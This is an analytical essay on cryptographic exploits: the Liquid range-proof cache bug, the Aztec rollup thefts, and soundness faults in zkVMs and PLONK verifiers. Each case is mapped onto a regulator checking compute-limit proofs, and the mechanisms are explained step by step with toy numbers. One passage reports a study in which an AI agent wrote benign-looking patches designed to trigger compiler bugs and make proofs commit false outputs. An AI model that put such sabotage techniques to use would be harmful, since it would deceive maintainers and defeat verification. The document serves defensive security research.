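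Liquid's September incident report attributes the theft to a bug in cached range-proof verification and says the attacker created about 4,000 unbacked L-BTC, according to The Block's *Liquid Network restores full bitcoin backing following $320 million exploit* (2026). The size and time of the withdrawal are also certain, because amounts become public when coins leave Liquid. Outside analysts had to reconstruct the rest from a chain that hides transaction amounts.

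They first had to find the invalid transaction. It was probably one of seven in Liquid's block 4,050,336, a block that Blockstream's node accepted and another public node did not. The same day, Sawinyh pointed to a large transaction with 64 inputs but said no one could tell from the chain which transaction was invalid. Bitquery and CertiK both later picked a much smaller one with a single input.

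Bitquery relied on the transaction's timing, where its outputs went, and a range proof whose length differed from that of every other proof the wallet had made. CertiK found stronger evidence. It compared one of the transaction's outputs with a valid output from a minute earlier, joined the four fields of each, and got the same 4,301 bytes. Two unrelated outputs would not match by chance over that length, and anyone can repeat the comparison from public data. The suspect output also has a script that makes it unspendable, as one would expect if the attackers meant to abandon a negative amount. The output's value is still hidden, so the figure of roughly −4,000 is inferred from what the attackers withdrew.

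It is less clear how the valid result got into the cache. A node deletes a cache entry once a block has used it, so the entry from the valid output should have been deleted before the invalid output arrived. CertiK concludes that another valid transaction with the same fields must have reached every accepting node in the short interval between the two outputs, but nobody has identified that transaction.

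Bitquery had proposed a different source. Over 14 hours, the attackers' wallet had put 68 outputs on the chain, all with the same range proof, apparently to make sure every node had the proof in its cache. Bitquery calls the link between these outputs and the cache bug "a fit, not a confirmation", and its own figures are evidence against the link. The joined fields of one of those outputs total about 4,235 bytes, too few to match the invalid output's 4,301. The attackers may have made the 68 outputs as practice.

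The accounts also disagree about which version of the software the nodes were running. Halborn, a security firm, blames a key that did not properly include the asset and the script, which describes the version before the August fix. Bitquery likewise says that everyone was running release 23.3.3, from April. But CertiK points out that the two outputs do not match under that older key, so the nodes that accepted the invalid one must have run code like the August fix. Narula also understood that older versions lacked the exploited bug, and the attackers themselves warned Blockstream that the chain was at risk "at latest commit", meaning in the newest code. CertiK's version seems the most likely, though nobody has published the software that the Federation's machines were running.

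### The withdrawal and the loss

Fifteen companies run the machines that approve Liquid's blocks and hold the keys to its bitcoin, and any eleven can move it. Before signing a withdrawal, the machines check that the bitcoin is going to an approved address and that somebody has destroyed the same amount of L-BTC. The attackers had no approved address, so they used SideSwap, a swap service that has one.

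SideSwap received an order for 4,000 L-BTC at 14:05 UTC. It had no way to distinguish these coins from any others, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers drain $320 million in Bitcoin from Liquid Network*. The Federation paid 3,996 BTC at 14:28, about 95% of the reserve. Both of the machines' checks were correct, and Liquid says nobody stole a key. SideSwap later acknowledged that it should have limited the size and speed of withdrawals.

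Four hours after the payment, the attackers left a note in a Bitcoin transaction calling themselves whitehats, meaning researchers who look for flaws in order to report them. The next day, after Blockstream told them it had patched the Federation's bridge nodes, they returned 3,400 BTC, or 85%. They kept 598.5 BTC, worth about $47 million, and demanded that Blockstream pay a 10% bounty out of its own money. Blockstream refused and called keeping the coins a crime, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Adam Back's Blockstream fights for USD 50 million after Liquid hack* (2026).

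Liquid stopped producing blocks on 7 September and resumed two days later with the patched software, but direct withdrawals through the Federation stayed closed for weeks. Blockstream covered the shortfall with its own bitcoin, and on 3 November the Federation announced that L-BTC was fully backed again. On 28 November the attackers moved the 598.5 BTC for the first time and sent 10 of them into transactions that mix many people's coins, as COINTURK's *Liquid saldırganları 82 gün sonra 10 BTC’yi CoinJoin’a taşıdı* reports. They have returned nothing more.

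### Detection by a second node

The first sign of trouble came before any bitcoin had left, when the two public websites showed different versions of Liquid's history. They differed because one of them, mempool.space, runs its own Liquid node, and that node's chain ended one block before the disputed one. Mempool.space publishes blockchain data and belongs to the Federation. Antoine Poinsot, a contributor to Bitcoin's main software, pointed out the disagreement that day.

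The two nodes were probably not running independently written programs. If Narula is right about the older versions, the node at mempool.space may have been running an earlier release of Elements. Sawinyh suggests instead that nodes with identical code may have reached different results because their caches held different entries. In that case, the node that refused the block might have accepted it if the right transaction had reached it first.

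The refusal also had no effect on the payment. The Federation's machines act on the result from their own software, and at least eleven signed. To steal enough keys, an attacker would have had to break into eleven companies, but a bug in code they all run needs to be exploited only once. Narula says 10,000 signers would have given no meaningful extra protection.

Nobody raised a public alarm until long after the money had gone:

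| UTC, 6 September | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:53 | Liquid produces the disputed block |
| 14:28 | The Federation pays out 3,996 BTC |
| 16:01 and 16:48 | The Federation processes two more batches of withdrawals |
| 18:23 | An independent researcher, acting on a tip, posts the large withdrawal |
| 19:58 | mempool.space posts an alert |
| 20:25 | Liquid confirms the incident |

The disagreement between the nodes therefore gave 35 minutes' warning before the payment, but this would have helped only if somebody had been watching for it and able to stop withdrawals.

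### Detection by counting the reserve

Liquid promises one bitcoin in reserve for every L-BTC, so anyone can look for counterfeits by comparing the reserve with the L-BTC supply. The alert from mempool.space came from an automatic comparison of the two. Protos' *How 4,000 BTC walked out of Blockstream’s Liquid Network* quotes it as "an unauthorized -4019 BTC withdrawal". About 4,003 BTC had left the wallet; the 4,019 figure included change that the transaction sent straight back.

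Blockstream's own website showed no problem that evening. Sawinyh compared the two:

| | Blockstream's explorer | mempool.space |
|---|---|---|
| L-BTC in circulation | 197.25 | 4,205.02 |
| Bitcoin in reserve | 197.47 | 197.47 |
| Apparent backing | 100% | 4.7% |

Blockstream's explorer cannot add up hidden balances, so it calculates the supply by subtracting withdrawals and destroyed coins from all the bitcoin that users ever deposited. When the attackers redeemed their counterfeit coins, the explorer recorded the withdrawal as if honest holders had redeemed 3,996 coins. This method can never reveal that someone has redeemed counterfeit coins, because each one lowers the calculated supply and the reserve by the same amount.

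The other website showed the right figure because its node had stopped at the last block before the counterfeits, when honest users held about 4,205 L-BTC. The reserve count therefore depended on the second node. If that node had accepted the block containing the counterfeits, its supply figure would presumably have fallen too.

Reserve counts can also produce false alarms. In January 2026 the mempool.space dashboard showed Liquid's backing at 82.4%. Blockstream's chief executive, Adam Back, said the site had failed to track all of the Federation's addresses, according to Protos' *Adam Back says Liquid BTC is collateralized after dashboard problem*. Like Zcash's turnstile, a reserve count cannot detect counterfeits that stay inside the network. The attackers exposed their counterfeit coins by redeeming nearly all of them at once.

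### What carries over to a compute total

A regulator's software could have the same bug even if the threshold circuit were flawless. Suppose it stores accepted proofs under the company's registration number followed by the number of the reporting period. Company 12 in period 3 and company 1 in period 23 both get the key 123. Once company 12 has submitted a genuine proof for period 3, company 1 can submit anything for period 23 and pass, because the software finds the key and skips verification. The range checks on the counters and on the difference d don't help, since they are enforced only when a proof is verified.

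The regulator can avoid this fault by not caching results. Liquid's nodes cache them because they check every payment on the network, minute by minute. A regulator would probably receive a few proofs a year from each company and could check every one in full. If it did cache results, the cache key would have to include the chip list, the limit, the period and the circuit version, each with its length.

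Narula points out that mathematically verifying the cryptography would not have caught Liquid's fault. She argues that protection against counterfeiting depends on the whole system, including parts such as databases and caches that she doubts anyone in the field verifies. She still thinks the components are worth verifying.

A second verifier would be more useful to a regulator than it was to Liquid, because the regulator could refuse any proof on which the two verifiers disagreed until someone explained why. Different teams should write the two programs, since offices running the same program would all have the same bugs. Even then, both programs would check proofs against the same circuit, so both would have accepted a false Orchard proof.

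Compute has no reserve to check a reported total against. Electricity records might give a rough independent estimate, but the computation per unit of energy varies with the chip and the task, so they would be unlikely to expose a company slightly over the limit.

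## Aztec's retired rollups, June 2026: two thefts through missing links

Liquid lost its bitcoin because its nodes accepted a range proof without checking it. In June 2026 two Ethereum contracts (programs that run on the blockchain and can hold money) checked their proofs in full, and each still paid thieves about $2 million. The proofs were valid, but they covered different data from what the contracts acted on.

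Aztec Labs wrote both contracts and had retired both products. The older, Aztec 2.0, closed in 2022 and is the payment system in which one of the company's engineers once found a missing 32-bit check. Aztec Connect, which gave users private access to lending and investment services, opened in 2022 and closed in 2023. Both were rollups, systems that process transactions off Ethereum and then send it a batch of them with a proof that the batch follows the rules. Each rollup's contract on Ethereum holds the coins. Users' balances are notes in a private ledger, and the contract stores only the root of that ledger's Merkle tree.

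The thefts were three days apart, and some accounts confuse them. *Aztec Bridge*, an account of the second theft on Rekt, a site for anonymous authors, begins with the cause of the first theft and gives the correct cause further down. The security firm BlockSec said at the time that the second theft was "not the same bug", according to The Block's *Aztec investigates $2 million exploit of deprecated payments product* (2026).

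### Aztec Connect: a deposit that the contract never collected

Depositing money in Aztec Connect took two steps. The user first sent coins to the contract, which recorded them as pending. The deposit then went into a batch. The batch's proof credited the user in the private ledger, and the contract reduced the pending amount by the same sum. If the user had no pending coins, the contract rejected the batch.

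Two pieces of software therefore had to read the same batch. According to Blockaid's *$2.19M Drained on Aztec*, the proof covered transactions in fixed groups of 32 rows. The settlement code, the part of the contract that moves real coins, went through the rows in order and stopped at a count that the submitter chose and sent with the batch.

Suppose a thief submits a batch with two rows and a count of 1:

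| Row | Transaction | Private ledger, under the proof | Settlement code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a harmless transfer | updated | processed |
| 2 | a deposit of 100 coins | thief credited with 100 | never reached |

The thief has sent no coins, but the check that would have noticed applies only to rows that the settlement code reaches. In the next batch the thief puts a withdrawal of 100 coins in row 1, and the contract pays it out of other users' money. The missing condition is

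rows settled by the contract = rows counted in the proof.

According to BlockSec's *~$5.98M Lost* (2026), the circuit treated a row as real if its position was below the count, and required a row to be real exactly when it contained data, so nobody could make a proof with the wrong count. But the count was not a public input (a value that the verifier supplies and that the proof is tied to), so the contract could not compare the circuit's count of 2 with the 1 in the submission. The designers could have fixed this by making the count a public input, or by having the contract refuse any batch with data beyond the submitted count.

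At 12:26 UTC on 14 June an attacker sent 14 batches in a single transaction. Seven created false balances in seven assets, and the other seven withdrew them. Aztec Labs put the loss at about $2.1 million in its first statement, which Rekt's *Aztec Connect* quotes. BlockSec estimated $2.15 million and Blockaid $2.19 million. The next morning someone using a different wallet took about $88,000 more through the same gap.

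Halborn adds a second flaw, that the contract validated only part of the proof data. BlockSec's and Blockaid's reconstructions explain the theft without it.

### Aztec 2.0: one root in two variables

Aztec 2.0 normally accepted batches only from approved operators. In case those operators stopped working, the contract had an escape hatch that opened at regular intervals and let anyone submit a proof for a single withdrawal. The proof had to show that the notes being spent were in the ledger's tree. The contract then compared the tree's root with the one it had stored.

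BlockSec's *~$18M Lost* (2026) traces the theft to two lines of the escape-hatch circuit. The first created a variable for the root and passed it to the part that checks whether a note is in the tree. The second, seventeen lines later, created another variable for the root, which the circuit made public. No constraint required the two variables to be equal. Orchard was missing a similar constraint, where a loop had its own copy of a point.

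The toy hash from the Tornado Cash example, x² + 3y modulo 101, shows what a thief could do. The real notes are 5 and 9, so the contract has stored the root 25 + 27 = 52. The thief invents a note 8 and pairs it with a 9 in his own tree, whose root is 64 + 27 = 91.

| Variable | Thief's value | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| root used for membership | 91 | does note 8 hash up to this root? | yes |
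| public root | 52 | does the contract have this root stored? | yes |

Unlike in Tornado Cash, every hash here is correct, but the tree exists only on the thief's computer. The missing condition is

root used for membership = public root,

and with it the thief could not have made a proof, since 91 is not 52. BlockSec found the same gap in the variables for the notes' owners, though it knows of no practical way to exploit it.

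The attacker made three withdrawals between 18:34 and 18:50 UTC on 17 June, taking 1,158 ETH, 150,000 DAI (a token worth about a dollar) and 0.47 renBTC. BlockSec gives the date as 18 June, which it already was in East Asia. The security firm PeckShield valued the stolen assets at $2.165 million, BlockSec at about $2.2 million, and Rekt, drawing on Aztec Labs' incident report, at $2.197 million.

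The researcher who first reported the withdrawal, three hours after it happened, could not tell whether the money had gone to its rightful owner or to a thief. By the next morning, analysts had worked out that it was a theft. They had the circuit's source code and could see that the withdrawal had emptied the contract.

### Whether this was the first theft of its kind

The second theft exploited a missing equality constraint in a live circuit. Auditors had been finding this type of fault for years, but no theft that exploited one was known. BlockSec, Rekt and The Block do not call this the first such theft, and the record only partly supports calling it that.

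zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* describes two earlier cases, from February 2026. An attacker drained a small payment pool called Veil (unrelated to the Zerocoin project of that name) of about $5,000. Researchers then emptied a lottery called Foom, which held about $1.5 million, before a thief could. Both used Groth16, a proof system that needs secret random numbers before its first use. The software starts with two of these values equal, as a placeholder, and the last step of the setup changes one of them. Both teams had skipped that step, which allowed anyone to produce an accepted proof of any statement. The circuits themselves were not to blame.

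Some months later zkSecurity wrote that it was still waiting for the first million-dollar theft from a live zero-knowledge protocol. If its list was complete, the Aztec Connect theft was the first of that size, and the Aztec 2.0 theft was the first known one through an under-constrained circuit. The 2019 attack on PIVX is an earlier case only if older kinds of proof count.

### Contracts that outlived their maintainers

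Aztec Labs gave Aztec Connect's users about a year's notice to withdraw. On 10 April 2024, shortly after the announced closing date, it upgraded the contract so that anyone could submit batches. That month it also gave up all its administrative powers over the retired contracts. Users who had not yet withdrawn would no longer need the company's help to do so.

According to BlockSec, the flaw in the count existed before this upgrade, but outsiders could not exploit it while only approved operators could submit batches. The upgrade removed that restriction without fixing the flaw.

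Blockaid, which sells monitoring of this kind, says its system flagged the first attacker's preparations six minutes before the theft, but there were no administrators with the power to pause the contract, change its code or freeze the coins. Pausing the Aztec 2.0 contract would have disabled its escape hatch, but Aztec Labs had given up the right to pause it.

While Aztec still controlled its rollups, it could deal with such faults. Its *Disclosure of recent vulnerabilities* describes a second flaw in Aztec 2.0, in the Bigfield library. The circuit checked a multiplication in two smaller number systems, which together determine the answer only if the numbers stay below a certain size. The range check allowed larger numbers, so a prover could have passed off a wrong product as correct. Two outsiders found the flaw and shared a $50,000 reward, and the company added stricter checks. Its records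 showed that nobody else had ever submitted a batch, even through the escape hatch, so it could rule out an attack by outsiders. According to Rekt, a critical flaw in Aztec Connect's code earned its finder $450,000 in 2023, and the company could fix it because it still held the administrative keys.

The developers had removed the faulty escape-hatch circuit from their source code years before the theft. The contract on Ethereum still held that circuit's verifying key, so it kept accepting proofs made for it. An audit of the current source code would have missed the flaw. After Veil and Foom, zkSecurity similarly noted that audits often exclude deployment, and the firm now plans to insist on reviewing it.

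If the company had kept the keys, users would have had to go on trusting it after it stopped running the product, because whoever can repair a contract can usually also change its rules. An investigator known as Specter argued that a team should withdraw the money from any contract it will not maintain and close the contract. But the remaining coins belonged to people who had lost access to their wallets or had never come back for their money, so the company would have had to hold the coins for owners it could not reach.

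The 2024 shutdown also created a new weakness when someone registered a default test account from a common developer tool as an approved operator of the Aztec 2.0 contract. The morning after the main theft, another person used that account to take the last 0.76 ETH.

After the thefts, the security firm TrustSec asked what an honest researcher should do after finding a flaw in a contract that nobody controls. Publishing the flaw alerts thieves. Moving the money to safety without permission carries legal risk, and automated traders may copy the transaction and take the coins first. Saying nothing leaves the flaw for someone else to find.

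### The two conditions in a compute proof

In a compute proof, the first condition becomes

readings added in the circuit = readings held by the regulator.

Suppose each chip sends its signed reading, sealed in a commitment, directly to the regulator. Four chips have done 5, 9, 10 and 12 units of work, so the total is 36 and the limit is 20. The circuit has room for many chips, and a private count determines how many rows it adds. The regulator's software confirms that the company's submission contains all four sealed readings. The company sets the private count to 2, the circuit adds only 5 and 9, and the proof for a total of 14 is valid. The proof covers fewer rows than the regulator checked, whereas in Aztec Connect it covered more rows than the contract settled.

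The regulator can close this gap by making the count a public input and comparing it with the number of chips on its register. A stronger repair also checks which readings the circuit adds. The regulator hashes all the sealed readings it holds into one number and supplies it as a public input. The circuit must recompute the hash from the same rows it adds up, so leaving out or replacing a reading changes the hash.

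That hash only helps if the circuit uses the public number itself and not a second variable that is supposed to equal it. The same is true of every public value in a threshold proof:

| Public value | Where the circuit uses it | What an untied copy would allow |
|---|---|---|
| limit T | d = T − S | the company sets its own limit |
| period | the message that each chip signed | low readings from an earlier period |
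| root of the chip register | the check that each key is registered | readings signed with keys the company made |
| hash of the sealed readings | the rows that the circuit adds | a total without the busiest chips |

For example, the regulator supplies a limit of 20 and sees a proof that is valid for 20. If the subtraction uses a separate variable for the limit, the company can set it to 40. Then d = 40 − 36 = 4, which passes the 5-bit check. All four counters are genuine and in range, and the total has not wrapped.

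The safest way to write such a circuit is to create one variable for each public value and pass it to every part that needs it. If the code creates two variables for the same value, one equality constraint can tie them together. BlockSec recommends that auditors trace every public input to the internal value it stands for. A tester can also change the proving software to give the two variables different values, then confirm that the verifier rejects the resulting proof.

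A regulator can switch off its own software, so unlike the Aztec 2.0 contract, it need not keep accepting proofs from a faulty circuit. It might still need old verifying keys to recheck proofs from earlier years. If the software chose the key from a version number in the company's submission, a company could make this year's proof with a retired circuit that had a published fault. The software should instead choose the key from the reporting period, and accept a retired key only when an official is rechecking a proof already on file.

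## Faults beneath the application: zkVMs and verifiers, 2025–2026

Aztec's engineers wrote their circuits by hand and left some values unconstrained. Instead of a circuit, a regulator could write an ordinary program, in a language such as Rust, that checks the chips' signatures, adds up the readings and compares the total with the limit. The company would run the program in a zkVM such as SP1 and send the regulator the proof.

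Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026), in *Proving the Wrong Program*, describe how this works. A compiler translates the program into instructions for a simple processor, usually RISC-V. The company's computer runs the instructions and records each one in a table, and the zkVM's circuit checks the table against the processor's rules. The program ends by committing its outputs, the values it makes public. The regulator checks the proof against those outputs and an identifier of the compiled program, without rerunning the program.

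The regulator's programmer no longer has to deal with field elements, bits or limbs. The zkVM's circuit already keeps every number within the processor's 32 or 64 bits, so nobody can enter 86 to stand for −15. But the regulator now depends on a circuit with hundreds of thousands of equations, a compiler, code libraries and a verifier, all written by other people. A fault in any of them can affect every program that uses it.

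If the company could choose the identifier, it could write a program that always outputs "under the limit" and produce a valid proof that this program ran. The regulator therefore has to compile the summing program itself and accept proofs only for the resulting identifier.

### Integers that wrap in a perfect zkVM

A 32-bit sum can wrap even in a perfect zkVM, as in the earlier example. Take the same limit of 1,000,000,000 units of 10¹⁵ operations, and 1,500 chips that have each done 3,000,000 units. The true total is 4,500,000,000 units, four and a half times the limit. The outcome depends on how the programmer wrote the addition:

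| Type of addition | Total the program compares | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, wrapping | 205,032,704 | accepted |
| 32-bit, stops on overflow | none | no proof |
| 32-bit, stays at the maximum | 4,294,967,295 | refused |
| 64-bit | 4,500,000,000 | refused |

With wrapping addition, every true total from 4,294,967,296 to 5,294,967,296 passes, and this band repeats every 4.29 billion units. About 23% of totals far above the limit therefore pass. A company that knew of the fault could run its chips a little longer to reach a total that passes.

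Rust's usual settings make this easy to miss. A test build stops when an addition overflows, but an optimised build, which developers run in a zkVM, wraps silently unless the programmer asks for a check. Some Rust integers also take their size from the processor. SP1 version 4 emulates a 32-bit processor and version 6.8.1 a 64-bit one, so the same source code could wrap in version 4 and give the right total in version 6.8.1.

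If the addition stops on overflow, the company gets no proof because, as Tan and colleagues explain, a program that fails a check commits nothing. This doesn't affect an honest company, because a total under the limit never overflows. A wider integer may still be too small, since a 64-bit variable cannot hold a limit of 10²⁶ single operations.

A programmer could make another mistake by copying the circuit's subtraction, d = T − S, into the program and testing whether d is at least 0. The processor's unsigned integers are never negative, so the test would always succeed. The program should compare S with T directly.

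### Errors in the compiler

The proof covers the compiled program, so if the compiler translates the source code wrongly, the company can get a valid proof of a computation that the regulator never wrote. Tan and colleagues collected 88 known translation errors in the Rust compiler and in LLVM, the shared software that Rust uses to optimise code. For each error, they compiled a small test program with two compilers that were identical except that one had the error fixed. On SP1, 48 of the 88 errors produced a wrong output, and on Jolt, a zkVM with a different proof system, 46 did. They ran the programs without generating proofs, which takes a lot of computation, but a zkVM proves whatever the run produced.

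Existing programs rarely trigger these errors by accident. The researchers compiled 13 programs from 10 popular SP1 projects with both the faulty and the repaired compilers, which gave 552 usable pairs. In 447 pairs, the two compiled programs were byte-for-byte identical, so no input could expose the error. Another 9 pairs differed only in layout. The remaining 96 gave the same outputs on every input tested, but this is weaker evidence because some programs had only a few inputs.

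An AI agent then had to trigger the errors on purpose by writing patches that looked like ordinary improvements and left the meaning of the source code unchanged. It succeeded for 12 of 366 combinations of project and error, in 11 of 20 projects, at about $40 per project. In four cases the program committed a wrong output, and in the other eight it failed on a valid input.

One of the four was an image editor that proves which edits somebody made to a signed photo. The patch added a fast method for small changes in brightness and left the rest, including a change of −128, to the existing library. To detect −128, the patch relied on the fact that negating it in 8 bits gives −128 again, since +128 does not fit. The compiler wrongly treated the negation as if it could not wrap. The fast method therefore ran with a change of zero, and the program committed the original photo as the darkened one.

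Reading the source code or proving it correct would not have revealed this, because the source code was correct. Tan and colleagues recommend building each change with several compilers and investigating any difference. This is practical for a regulator's summing program, which would be short and rarely change. The regulator might also be able to switch off the compiler's optimisations, which contained most of the LLVM errors. The researchers reject this for their projects because the proofs would cost too much, but a regulator that needs a few proofs a year might accept the cost.

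The attack also needs someone whose patches the project accepts. Even if the regulator wrote the whole program itself, a company could still contribute to the open-source libraries the program uses.

### RISC Zero: two registers taken for one

Tkachov's *Circuit Breaker* reports that on 15 May 2025 the researcher Christoph Hochrainer found a constraint missing from the circuit of RISC Zero, a widely used zkVM made by the company of the same name. The fault, CVE-2025-52484, affected every instruction that reads two registers (the processor's small working stores) and writes to a third. A dishonest prover could make the circuit treat the value in the first register as equal to the value in the second.

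Tkachov's example program computes the remainder of 7 divided by 5, which is 2. If the circuit uses 5 for both numbers, the remainder is 0 and the verifier accepts it. He also claims that a prover could have proved any remainder, even 50,000, though mixing up the two registers does not by itself explain that.

A threshold program would accept any total if the compiler used RISC-V's less-than instruction for the final test and the circuit treated the two numbers being compared as equal. The instruction writes 1 to a third register if the first number is below the second, and 0 otherwise. With a limit of 20 and a total of 36, it checks 20 < 36 and writes 1, which means the company is over the limit. If the circuit treats the two numbers as equal, the comparison becomes 36 < 36 or 20 < 20, and either one gives 0, which means the company is within the limit.

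Application developers could not have prevented this, because the fault was in the circuit beneath every program. Version 2.1.0 fixed it with changes to two code repositories, one for the zkVM and one for its constraints. RISC Zero also used a built-in emergency stop to disable the affected verifiers on blockchains, according to GitHub's *zkVM Underconstrained Vulnerability* (2025). Contracts that used RISC Zero's official router, which directs each proof to a current verifier, needed no change.

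The company rated the fault critical and paid Hochrainer $50,000. Its entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2025-52484*, shows a score from GitHub of 2.7 out of 10, or "low". Orchard's missing constraint scored 9.3, although both faults let a prover get false statements accepted. A regulator that used these scores to decide what to patch could have left the RISC Zero fault in place.

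In August 2025 RISC Zero disclosed another under-constrained circuit, this time in division, as GitHub's *RISC Zero Underconstrained Vulnerability* (2025) records.

### Testing zkVMs with false witnesses

Hochrainer found the fault with a fuzzer, a program that automatically creates many test cases, described in *Arguzz* (2025). The fuzzer generates several versions of a calculation that must all give the same answer, and combines them into one program that reports whether they agree. An honest run should report agreement. The fuzzer then alters one instruction during the run and lets the wrong value spread through the rest of the calculation. If the program reports disagreement and the verifier still accepts the proof, the circuit has a soundness fault.

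Researchers tested six zkVMs and found eleven new bugs in three of them, RISC Zero, Nexus and Jolt. Three bugs broke soundness and eight broke completeness. The Nexus circuit did not constrain part of the value that an instruction stores in memory.

In late 2026, *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* described a more targeted fuzzer called BEAK. The paper lists 60 rules that every zkVM circuit must enforce, for example that the remainder of a division is smaller than the divisor. BEAK generates inputs that bring a rule into play, then tampers with the witness at that step. If the equations near the altered step still hold, the researchers generate a full proof and count a bug only if the real verifier accepts it. Separately, BEAK compares the zkVM's results on honest runs with those of a trusted simulator.

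BEAK found 25 of 37 known bugs in six zkVMs, while Arguzz found 5 in the same time. BEAK found all 9 bugs that showed up in honest runs but only 16 of the 28 that needed a false witness. It found all 11 known bugs in OpenVM, but only 2 of 9 in SP1 and 1 of 5 in RISC Zero. The RISC Zero bug it found appears to be a counting error, which means that neither tool caught the missing register constraint in this comparison, even though Arguzz had originally discovered it.

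BEAK also found 14 new bugs: six in Pico, five in OpenVM, two in Nexus and one in RISC Zero. The developers confirmed and fixed all of them. The paper describes some as critical faults that allow forged proofs and others as crashes, but does not rate them individually.

Three of the new bugs, each in a different zkVM, concerned register x0, which RISC-V requires to always hold 0. Compilers use it whenever a program needs a zero, such as at the start of a sum. If a company could put −20 there, the total of 36 from the small example would come out as 16.

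Another bug, in Pico, was a field overflow like those in the threshold circuit. A zkVM timestamps every memory access and requires the timestamps to increase, so that a program always reads the latest value. In Pico, this check could wrap around the field's prime, about 2³¹. A company that exploited this might be able to feed the program an out-of-date running total.

Both fuzzers missed known faults, so a clean result from either is only weak evidence that a zkVM is sound. Several groups are now trying to prove by machine that the circuits are correct.

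### OpenVM: a scaling factor from the wrong set

A program in a zkVM usually relies on libraries for cryptography. OpenVM, another zkVM, supplies one for pairings, which combine points from two elliptic curves and are used in many signature and proof systems. To verify such a signature, the program multiplies several pairings together and checks whether the result is 1.

The last step of that calculation raises a number f to an enormous power, which takes many instructions. The prover can spare the program this work by supplying two extra numbers. Here is a version modulo 101, in which the true answer is yes if f²⁰ = 1. The prover supplies c and a scaling factor u, and the program checks that

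f × u = c¹⁰.

In this field, (c¹⁰)²⁰ is always 1. If u²⁰ is also 1, then f²⁰ must be 1. Both u = 1 and u = 10 are safe.

Suppose f is 2. Then f²⁰ is 95, so the true answer is no. A dishonest prover can write c = 1 and u = 51. The equation holds because 2 × 51 = 102, which wraps to 1, but 51 is not a safe scaling factor.

The safe factors belong to a subfield, a smaller number system inside the large one. The last step of the real calculation turns every non-zero member of the subfield into 1. OpenVM's library did not check that the prover's factor was in the subfield. Chaliasos and Pham (2026) report in *AI meets Cryptography 2* that this let a dishonest prover forge any pairing equality. OpenVM added the check in version 1.6.0, and the fault is listed as CVE-2026-46669.

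The zkVM's circuit was correct, and programs that did not use the library were safe. If chips signed their counters with BLS, a common pairing-based signature scheme, a company could have forged signatures on counters of zero.

Chaliasos and Pham work at zkSecurity, whose AI auditor, zkao, found the fault in a scan that took more than nine and a half hours. People at the firm confirmed the finding before reporting it. Simpler set-ups with general AI models had already labelled several findings as critical or high, but none were exploitable. Chaliasos and Pham think a zkVM has too many connected parts for those set-ups, because modules that are each secure can be insecure in combination.

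### Dusk: values the verifier took on trust

Dusk, a blockchain with private payments, had a fault in its verifier for the PLONK proof system, though its circuit for those payments was correct.

Like Orchard's proof system, PLONK puts a circuit into a table. In each row, public numbers called selectors determine whether the row adds, multiplies or does something else. The verifier combines all the rows into one equation and tests it at a random point. The prover supplies the value of each column at that point, and an opening proof shows that each value matches an earlier commitment.

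Sheoran and Wik, in *Unverified evaluations in Dusk's PLONK*, found that Dusk's verifier accepted four selector values from the prover without checking them against the commitments in its own verifying key. Suppose the equation at the random point is qA + B = 0 modulo 101, where q is a selector value that should be 7, and the prover's other columns determine A and B. If A and B don't satisfy the equation with q = 7, the prover can make it hold by submitting q = −B/A instead, as long as A isn't zero.

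| Prover | A | B | q supplied | qA + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, true statement | 10 | 31 | 7 | 101, which wraps to 0 |
| Dishonest, true selector | 9 | 20 | 7 | 83 |
| Dishonest, false selector | 9 | 20 | 9 | 101, which wraps to 0 |

The dishonest prover learns the random point, solves the equation for q and sends the answer. This works for any false statement, so none of the circuit's constraints can prevent it. In a threshold proof, a false total could pass regardless of the signatures, the range checks and the comparison with the limit.

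On a local test network, Sheoran and Wik created 2,000 DUSK from nothing and sent 1,337 of them to an honest wallet, which showed the payment as confirmed. They reported the fault on 13 February 2026, and the developers wrote a fix by the next day. The verifier now checks the four selector values against the commitments, along with the other values.

A December 2023 audit of the PLONK library had missed the fault. Sheoran and Wik suggest that reviewers think of selectors as public parts of the circuit and so assume the verifier supplies them. They recommend listing every value in the proof and confirming that the verifier either computes it or checks it against a commitment.

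Jellyfish, a PLONK library from Espresso Systems, had a related fault. The verifier's random challenge is supposed to depend on all of the prover's values, but 9 of the 15 values for table lookups had no effect on it, so a prover could adjust them after seeing the challenge. The researchers who found the fault knew of no live system using Jellyfish's lookup mode.

Tan and colleagues report that the payment protocol Payy lost about $1.9 million to a forged withdrawal in September 2026. The attacker exploited a bug in the proof software that Payy had built on, although Payy's own circuit was correct.

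Sheoran and Wik note that forged coins on Dusk would have been hard to tell from real ones. But the forged proofs should be easier to recognise than Orchard's. The selectors are public, so anyone who has an old proof can compute the four true values and compare them with the ones the prover sent, which would always match in an honest proof.

### Scroll: a verifier that let the proof choose

Scroll, which proves the execution of Ethereum programs, builds on OpenVM and checks its proofs in a contract on Ethereum. It has had to repair this chain of software repeatedly:

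- In April 2025 it made an emergency upgrade because of a bug in OpenVM. Scroll (2025) judged that nobody could have meaningfully exploited it, because only approved parties can make proofs there. A compute regulator could not say the same.
- A month later, two bugs in the proof-checking code of Plonky3, a library that OpenVM depends on, forced it to replace the verifier contract, according to the Scroll Security Council.
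- In February 2026 the program that Scroll proves was missing a check on pairing inputs. For certain invalid inputs, Scroll (2026) explains, the program answered 1 where Ethereum's software answers 0.
- The move to OpenVM 1.6.0 required another new verifier contract, according to Scroll's *Announcement*, because the release tightened the constraints.

A regulator that used a zkVM would have to make similar upgrades and would need people authorized to make them quickly. Until 1 June 2026, nine of the twelve members of an independent council had to approve such a change at Scroll. Since then, approval from three of four people on Scroll's own team has been enough, according to L2BEAT, which monitors such systems.

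In November 2026 the fault was in the verifier contract, where bytes of the submitted proof determined which function ran. An Ethereum contract normally contains several functions, and the first four bytes of a message to it select one. If the sender of a proof controls that selection, the function that checks proofs may never run.

Suppose a regulator's software reads the number of the routine to run from the start of each submission. Routine 1 checks a proof and returns 1 if it is valid, and routine 2 returns the software's version number, which is also 1. A company can start its submission with a 2 and put anything after it, and the software will receive a 1 and record a valid proof. To prevent this, the software should always call routine 1 and treat the whole submission as data to be checked.

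Scroll rechecked 748 past results. A recheck can be more conclusive after a verifier fault than after a circuit fault like Orchard's, because a corrected verifier will reject old false proofs without needing the secret witness. A regulator could do the same if it had kept each full proof and its public values, but not if it had recorded only that the proof was accepted.

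## Six automated tools against seventy real bugs

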